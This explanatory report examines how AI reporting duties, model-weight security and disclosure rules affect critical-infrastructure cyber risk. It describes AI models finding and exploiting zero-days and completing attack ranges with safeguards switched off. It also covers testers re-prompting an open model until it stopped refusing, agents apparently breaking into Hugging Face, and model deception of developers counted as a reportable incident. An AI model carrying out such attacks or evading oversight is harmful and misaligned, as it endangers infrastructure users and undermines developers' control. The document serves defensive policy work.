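# Cybersecurity risks that AI policy can create for critical infrastructure: reporting duties, model-weight protection and vulnerability disclosure

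## How can a rule about AI affect the security of a power grid or a water plant?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as electricity, water, health care, finance and transport. The US legal definition, which dates from 2001 and appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Almost all of these systems now depend on computers, so an attacker can sometimes stop a pump or black out a district remotely.

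Since the spring of 2026, the strongest AI models have been able to find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them at low cost. Governments and AI companies have rules, some of them very new, about who must report flaws and incidents, who may use the strongest models, and when a person who finds a flaw may publish it. These rules are meant to reduce attacks, but each one also changes who has sensitive information or useful tools, and a badly designed rule can make a power grid easier to attack.

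### Office computers and plant computers

A water treatment plant uses two kinds of computers. Office staff use ordinary laptops and servers for email, billing and payroll. On the plant floor, small, rugged controllers read sensors, open valves, start pumps and set the chlorine dose, while an operator watches the readings on a screen. These plant-floor systems are operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A billing server crash delays the bills, but a controller crash may stop a pump or cause the chlorine dose to drift.

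The two networks usually connect somewhere, because managers want production figures and equipment makers want to do maintenance remotely. An attacker who tricks an office worker into giving up a password may therefore be able to reach the controllers.

Plant engineers can seldom install patches (software changes that remove a vulnerability) as quickly as offices do. A controller commonly stays in service for ten or fifteen years, sometimes longer, and its maker may have stopped writing patches for it. Restarting it interrupts the process it controls, so the engineers wait for a planned shutdown, which may come once or twice a year. They also have to test the patch first, because a change that delays a valve by half a second could damage equipment or hurt someone, and the maker may support only the software versions it has certified. Slow patching is often sound engineering, but attackers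 can exploit the vulnerability until the patch is installed.

Small operators also have a staffing problem. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, David Mussington, who headed infrastructure security at the US cyber agency CISA from 2021 to 2024, describes small-town water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals that run such equipment without a security team that can operate advanced AI tools.

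### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. For example, in early 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used their new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found a flaw that was 27 years old.

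OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data it has sent over a connection but the other side has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation arrives, the code checks where the confirmed range ends but not where it starts. An attacker can therefore overflow the arithmetic by sending a starting number about two billion away from any real one. This makes two comparisons true that should never be true together. The code then deletes the only entry in its list and tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, which crashes the machine. Anyone able to reach the machine over a network could do this repeatedly. The search that found this bug took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

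The water plant's firewall, which separates the office network from the controllers, might run OpenBSD. When the flaw is discovered, it is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. Anthropic sets its own limit at 90 days plus 45. Secrecy matters most during the embargo, because a leak would give attackers a head start against every machine that runs the software, and no owner could patch yet.

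Once the maker releases a patch, the flaw is mostly no longer secret, even if nobody has published anything about it. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and use the changes to find the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, and the time until everyone has installed the fix is called the patch gap. Finding a flaw this way used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

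Those figures come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a June study in which Anthropic measured how much of that delay its models remove. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The model turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had put that fix in its public source code 18 days before releasing the repaired browser, so an attacker reading the code could have been ready before ordinary users could update. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the model had no source code to read, it also built eight complete exploits, for about $2,000 each.

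Both tests leave out part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's engine alone, and the Windows ones assume that the attacker already has an ordinary user's access to the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But Xiao and colleagues removed what had been the slowest step, and they single out industrial control systems and medical devices as the equipment this will leave more exposed. Microsoft's automatic patching service takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines enrolled in it, while a plant that can restart its equipment only twice a year may take six months to install one. Attackers can start work the day a patch is released, so the release puts that plant at greater risk until it installs the patch.

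### Model weights, and what a copy leaves behind

Whether an attacker can use a model like Mythos Preview depends on who holds its weights. Model weights are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. This lets it stop misuse by scanning requests with classifiers (smaller programs that look for signs of an attack), banning customers, tightening filters that have failed, or withdrawing the model. These controls are separate from the weights, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but a person who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away.

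The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two Chinese ones in mid-2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, and the testers repeated the request until it complied, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the shorter lag held for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November. However, AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump.

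A closed model's safeguards can also fail. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them fallible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of test requests built to trick it into helping with an attack, up from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring to catch some of the requests the model fails to refuse, but someone using a stolen copy would not face those extra checks.

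### What AI models could do by December 2026

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Given known flaws in an older version of Firefox, Anthropic's previous best model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. Because of such results, Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

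Finding a hole in a program is one step in breaking into an organisation. To test the whole sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One called "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It failed on "Cooling Tower", the range built around operational technology, but as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* makes clear, it got stuck in the office part of that network and never properly met the industrial part. A later version of the same model then completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, a result in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

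That result is the most relevant to a water plant. Some people had hoped that the obscurity of industrial equipment would protect it. In May, Mussington said that leading models completed an average of 1.3 of 7 steps in realistic attacks on control systems because they had seen so little of the specialised protocols that controllers use. He expected them to improve. Three completed runs out of ten suggest that they were already improving, but both test ranges were small, had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

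OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level on its internal scale, which means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By the end of the year, the test networks had defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every run they completed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

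The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so these runs are better evidence of what a stolen copy could do than of what a paying customer could do. Other conditions also helped the attacker. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff were watching, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. "Zero Energy" imitates a research company and has no pumps or valves, but it resembles the kind of network an intruder would have to cross to reach such equipment.

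Attacks on real organisations have so far been cruder. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, in early November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen software makers fix hundreds of flaws in a single update but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, and that none of the weaknesses they used was new. The two accounts are consistent if criminals are mostly using AI to exploit known weaknesses faster, and operational technology (OT) has a great many of these. According to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement,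 AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure will come within two years.

### Three kinds of rule, and how each can backfire

Reporting duties require an infrastructure operator, a software maker or an AI developer to tell an official body about an incident or a vulnerability. This collects details of unfixed flaws in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. Officials might also misuse the details, for instance by passing them to the state's own hackers. Filling in forms for a regulator during an attack also takes engineers away from responding to it.

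Weight protection and access limits keep strong models away from people who would misuse them. Developers guard the weights against theft, and the research organisation RAND grades this protection in security levels. Developers or a government also decide who may use the model and when. These restrictions can deprive defenders of tools. Mussington complains that the early-access programme for Mythos Preview included firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase but left out the small utilities he used to work with.

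Disclosure rules determine when someone who finds a vulnerability may publish it. Early publication can help attackers exploit the vulnerability while the plant waits for its next shutdown to install a fix. A long embargo stops people who know about the vulnerability from warning the plant, whose engineers might otherwise have disconnected the affected machine or monitored it more closely.

A rule that creates one of these harms isn't necessarily a bad one, because its risks have to be compared with the risks of not having it, which are easy to forget. For example, a government database of unfixed flaws is a tempting target, but the flaws exist whether or not anyone lists them, and an attacker with a strong model can now find many of them alone. The harm from the database is therefore limited to attacks that a thief could not have managed without it, and must be weighed against the attacks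 that its warnings prevented. As attackers' tools improve, a leaked list adds less to what they could have found anyway. An embargo on disclosing a flaw also protects less, because other models can find a flaw that one model found overnight.

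## Who must report what, to whom, and how soon?

Laws in the United States and the European Union require reports from companies that develop AI, operators of infrastructure, and makers of software and devices. Most reports describe harm that an attack or a malfunction has already done. Some describe a vulnerability that attackers are using and that the maker may not have fixed yet, and a few describe how an AI company protects its models. Some of these reports would be more useful to a thief than others, so it matters which kind each law requires.

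### AI developers in the United States

The first American duty of this kind came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their safety test results, and the physical and digital measures they took to protect the weights. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting this information every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

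The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois have adopted its threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm McDermott notes the match for Illinois in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the same start date for SB 315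 as for New York's law, so as of December 2026 only California's duty is binding.

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while giving officials the means to check what they claim. Incident reports are one of those means, and the three states define a reportable event, a "critical safety incident", in the same words. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the Californian text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has four categories:

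- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

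A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

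Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of reportable incident under California's SB 53 require actual harm. They argue that developers should have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt. California said that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

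The definition also has a gap for attacks on infrastructure. Its clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. Suppose a criminal gang pays for access to a frontier model and uses it to black out a city, approving each step and causing more than $1 billion in damage. On a plain reading, the developer has nothing to report, because the gang supervised the attack, nobody stole the weights, and the model did as its user asked. If the gang had instead left the model to act unsupervised, the same blackout might well count.

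California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The California and New York forms also cover whether the company was using the model internally. Illinois includes this on its form but not in its list of what the developer must disclose. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which mostly regulates banks and insurers. A developer in Illinois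 reports to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but officials may still share them with other parts of government. Before doing so, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. New York officials may consider these risks but don't have to. The public gets an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

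Companies of any size must report if they train a model above the threshold. But the fines in New York and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those fines are up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for a later one.

### AI developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models they are built on. The sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk, include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. If such a system leads to a "serious incident", its provider must tell the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The provider generally has 15 days to report, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The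 Act's rules for high-risk uses of this sort do not apply until December 2027.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. A signatory sends a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days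 after that.

The five-day limit matters most here, because the Code requires companies to report a theft of weights even if nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. An American state would learn of the same theft only after an injury, unless the company reported it voluntarily. In Europe, the blackout in the example above would also be reportable if its effects were irreversible, whether or not a human was directing the model. European and American officials could in principle pool what they learn. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

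### Infrastructure operators

In March 2022 the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires an operator to report a serious cyber incident to the cyber agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Neither deadline applies until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Poireault (2026) in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

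More than four years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Listed companies and operators in particular sectors have other duties under separate rules. Everyone else can report voluntarily through an online form that CISA expanded in November. The form now asks whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking techniques or an insider. It describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, so that CISA can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated.

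The draft rule covers any organisation in the 16 official infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and some types of organisation regardless of size. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. About 72,000 of these are defence contractors, which already report to the Pentagon. CISA proposed to include water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Most American water systems are smaller, so many utilities with no security staff would not have to report an attack, and CISA might never learn of it.

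A CIRCIA report must contain far more than a state AI report. The statute requires a description of the affected systems and the effect on operations and, where applicable, the vulnerabilities the attacker exploited, the defences in place and the methods used. The draft would also make operators keep logs, messages and other evidence for two years. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis warned that this protection does not cover the incident itself, or answers that an operator gives under a subpoena, which CISA will be able to issue. Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork.

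Europe already has a comparable duty under the NIS2 Directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, water, health, banking, transport and other sectors, plus a few kinds of smaller organisation. Operators must report any "significant" incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Within 24 hours, the operator sends an early warning to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to a regulator, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours, it adds a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the intruder. It sends a full account with the likely root cause a month later. Where possible, the CSIRT has to respond within 24 hours of the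 early warning and offer advice if the operator wants it.

### Makers of software and devices

The newest duties fall on the companies whose products the operators buy. Since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell in the EU to report severe incidents affecting the security of their products and any "actively exploited" vulnerability. A vulnerability is actively exploited when a malicious actor is known to be using it. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that the bodies that support open-source projects have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the product.

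The first two deadlines are the same as those of NIS2. A manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Security experts had campaigned against the 24-hour duty before the law passed. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer files once, on a single online platform, and the report goes to the CSIRT of its home country and, except in the most exceptional cases, to ENISA at the same time. The home CSIRT then forwards it to CSIRTs wherever the product is sold, although it may delay this on security grounds. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about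 it, which may be the most useful requirement for a water plant.

The Act's scope suits infrastructure in one respect, because the reporting duty also covers products put on the market before the rest of the Act applies in December 2027, including many of the old controllers that plants still run. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so the duty does not cover a hospital's infusion pumps.

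Whether the Act covers an AI product depends on how the customer gets it. The Act applies to software and hardware that can connect to a device or a network, with no exception for AI. It covers a coding assistant that a customer installs and a camera that uses AI to spot intruders. It mostly does not cover a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers, because a remote service counts only as part of a product that needs the service to work. Coverage of open-weight models is less clear, because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. The Act also excludes most free software that nobody supplies commercially.

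The word "exploited" also excludes most of the flaws AI models have been finding. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD would not have triggered the duty while no attacker was known to be using it, nor would the thousands of other flaws that models have found before any attacker did. Manufacturers may report such flaws voluntarily. China, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

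### The duties side by side

| Law and reporter | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Exempt from public-records requests |
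| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027): frontier AI developers | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Same as California | Exempt, including after transfer to another agency |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027): frontier AI developers | Same | Same as New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Exempt from public-records requests |
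| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 for infrastructure): providers of AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | The incident and the system's part in it; the first report may be incomplete | Authorities have a duty of confidentiality |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Events, harm, the model's involvement, the response | Same |
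| CIRCIA (not in force by 10 November 2026): US infrastructure operators | Serious cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | Systems affected, effects, vulnerabilities exploited, defences in place, attacker's methods | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on use as evidence |
| NIS2: EU infrastructure operators | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National CSIRT or regulator | Suspected cause, then severity and technical traces, then root cause | CSIRT may inform the public after consulting the operator |
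| Cyber Resilience Act: makers of products sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerability; severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix (or one month for incidents) | Home CSIRT and ENISA, then other CSIRTs | Product and countries, then the general nature of the problem, then full details | Platform has security measures; CSIRT may delay passing reports on |

If an intruder, with help from an American AI model, broke into a German water utility through a zero-day in its pump controllers and stopped the supply for a day, the utility would have to warn the German authorities within 24 hours of noticing. The controllers' maker would have to report within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting its product. The AI developer would have two days to report under the Code, but only if it found out that its model was involved and only if a day without water counts as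 irreversible, which is doubtful. It probably wouldn't have to report to the American states. The authorities would therefore learn of the attack and the flaw quickly, but they might never learn that AI played a part, because the utility usually can't tell from an intrusion whether the attacker used AI.

### Which report would help an attacker most

Someone who read the maker's report on the German controllers could attack other utilities that use them before those utilities had a fix to install.

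The Cyber Resilience Act limits this danger through its timetable. In the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer need state little more than which product is affected and where it is sold. After 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and of the exploit, and any steps users can take. The full technical description is due only once a fix exists. That is sensible, but knowing the general nature of a flaw helps an attacker more now than it did when the EU passed the law in 2024. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs partly because nobody told the model where to look, and a thief who knew the product and the type of flaw would presumably need far fewer. The final report would help an attacker less, even against a target that can't patch for six months, because by then the patch itself reveals the flaw.

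The duty covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so a leak would add more attackers to those already at work. A leaked list of flaws that no attacker had yet found would be worse, but neither the EU nor the three American states require anyone to compile one.

Reports of harm are usually less useful to an attacker because they describe one victim and one past event. An intruder would learn almost nothing from the report a Californian AI developer has to file. A CIRCIA report would reveal more because it has to identify the vulnerabilities exploited and the defences in place. If the intruder got in through a controller that forty other utilities also use and can patch only at their next shutdown, the victim's report would also show how to attack those utilities.

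Reports on a developer's defences would interest someone who wants to steal a model. They would not give anyone control of infrastructure equipment, and the thief would still have to get past the defences described. But the harm could last longer than the harm from a leaked software flaw, because a software maker can patch a flaw but nobody can recall stolen weights. Biden's order would have given the federal government this kind of information every quarter. The state laws require less of it. Large developers must publish a framework that covers several topics, including how they secure unreleased weights, but they may redact whatever would endanger their security. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The states must restrict access to those summaries, and in California and Illinois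 only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028 that includes a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. An unredacted copy of the audit report would be useful to a spy. The developer can make the auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, and it has to give the state only a redacted version. But the law also exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to hold some.

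## Could a central store of reports become a target?

An attacker who breaks into one pump maker's network might find one or two unfixed flaws, but one who breaks into the agency that collects reports from every pump maker could find all of the reported flaws at once. Security experts used this argument against the Cyber Resilience Act while the EU was still negotiating it. Critics now use it against Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the US government launched in July 2026 to collect vulnerability reports, check them and pass them on. The risk is real, but its size for a water utility depends mostly on how many copies of each report exist and how long the flaw stays unfixed.

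### The experts' letter of 2023

On 3 October 2023, a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the European commissioner Thierry Breton and two other people involved in the negotiations, objecting to the duty to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, when a fix would seldom be ready. EFF, an American digital-rights group that joined the letter, counted 56 signatories, from organisations including Google, Panasonic, Trend Micro and the research group Citizen Lab. The letter, reproduced in full in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warns that dozens of agencies would have "a real-time database of software with unmitigated vulnerabilities". The experts conceded that the draft did not ask for a full technical assessment, but they thought a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that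 it existed. They also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that researchers would stop telling manufacturers about flaws if each disclosure led to many official notifications.

The experts wanted the EU to drop the reporting duty altogether. Failing that, they wanted manufacturers to report only flaws that users could already fix, and to do so within 72 hours of the patch or other remedy becoming public. They also asked the EU to ban the use of the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, exempt good-faith research, and adopt an existing international standard on disclosure as the baseline.

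Eleven organisations, including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, had sent a milder letter that June, reproduced in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023). They would have accepted reports on unfixed flaws if the reports left out the technical details needed to build an exploit. If a flaw had done no serious harm, they wanted manufacturers to have a reasonable time to fix it before reporting it, and they gave 90 days as the usual standard.

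The Act passed in 2024 kept the 24-hour deadline but postponed the full description of a vulnerability until a fix exists. The Commission's original draft had asked for details in the first report. The Act does not require reports on flaws that researchers exploit in good faith, and it lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on. Legislators did not add the ban on offensive use. The experts therefore did not get their main demand, but the database they feared will hold much less about each flaw before it is fixed.

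### The arithmetic of copies

The number of copies strongly affects how many vulnerabilities leak. If 1,000 manufacturers each know of one unpatched vulnerability in their own product, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, an average of 20 vulnerabilities will leak per year.

Suppose that each manufacturer also sends a report to one central store, which has the same 2% chance of a breach. A vulnerability stays secret only if both copies do, which has a 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, chance of happening. The expected number of leaks rises to about 40. Half of that risk is concentrated in the central store, which leaks nothing in 49 years out of 50 and all 1,000 vulnerabilities in the other.

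If 27 national authorities hold copies instead of one central store, a vulnerability stays secret only if the manufacturer and all 27 authorities avoid a breach. If each has a 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all 28 do is 0.98^28, or about 57%, so the expected number of leaks is about 430. In a typical year, there is a 42% chance that at least one authority loses the entire list.

| Who holds a copy | Expected leaks in a year, nothing patched | Chance that all 1,000 leak together | Expected leaks if each flaw is secret for only a month |
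|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers only | 20 | Practically zero | 2 |
| Manufacturers and one central store | 40 | 2% | 3 |
| Manufacturers and 27 authorities | 430 | 42% | 46 |

The last column drops the least realistic assumption, that nobody patches anything. It is based instead on reports arriving evenly through the year, the maker fixing each flaw after a month, and a thief taking whatever is in the store on a single day. The totals fall by about nine-tenths, but 27 extra copies are still far worse than one. Faster patching therefore reduces the danger from any store, but it does not justify having more of them. An intruder who stays hidden for a year can read each new report as it arrives, which brings the totals back towards the larger numbers.

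The calculation also assumes that every report goes to every authority, but under the Cyber Resilience Act, reports go only to the countries where the product is sold. If each report went to six countries instead of 27, the expected number would be about 130.

Breaches are not independent, because national teams probably use some of the same software and a single flaw could expose several of them in the same week. This overlap lowers the expected loss, since a second theft of the same list gives attackers nothing new. The assumption that an authority is as likely to suffer a breach as a manufacturer could be wrong in either direction. An authority may have better security than a small pump maker, but it also attracts more skilled attackers. To keep the expected number of leaks down to 40, each of the 27 authorities would need a yearly breach risk below 0.08%, or about one in 1,300, and no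 organisation connected to the internet could be confident of achieving that.

### What happened when intruders reached real stores

Mozilla disclosed in September 2015 that someone had been reading the restricted part of its bug tracker. The intruder had the password of a privileged user, who had apparently reused it on another website that was breached. Mozilla confirmed access going back a year and saw signs of it a year before that. The intruder read about 185 restricted entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those by the time the intruder saw them. Of the other ten, three stayed open for more than four months, one for 335 days. Mozilla knew that attackers had used one of the ten to steal files from the computers of people who visited a Russian news site, but it had no data showing that the others had been used in attacks.

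The evidence is less clear in Microsoft's case. In October 2017, Reuters reported, citing five former employees, that a hacking group had broken into the company's internal bug database in early 2013. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used software, and the former employees said that little more than a password protected it. Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, but did not tell the public about the database breach. It also compared the stolen entries with attacks on other organisations and found that attackers had used some of the same flaws, but concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the company had too little data to be sure, partly because it relied on automatic crash reports, and a well-made exploit may not cause a crash.

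The case closest to critical infrastructure is the break-in at CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' assessments of their own weak points and their security plans. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti products. The intruder installed a program for controlling the device and used it several times over two days. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that data left the system, but it still had to warn the plants that someone might have seen their plans. No attack on a chemical plant has been publicly linked to the break-in.

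CISA's mistake with its cloud keys was more embarrassing, although it did not involve a store of vulnerabilities. A contractor copied internal files to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they stayed for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes 844 megabytes of data, including administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and a list of plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems. The security firm GitGuardian sent nine automatic alerts, but nobody answered. After a journalist got through to CISA in May 2026, the agency still took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys. Cybersecurity Dive found that CISA had no playbook for such a leak, although it had told others for years to write them. CISA checked its logs and concluded that the credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environment" (quoted by ASIS International) and that no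 mission data was exposed.

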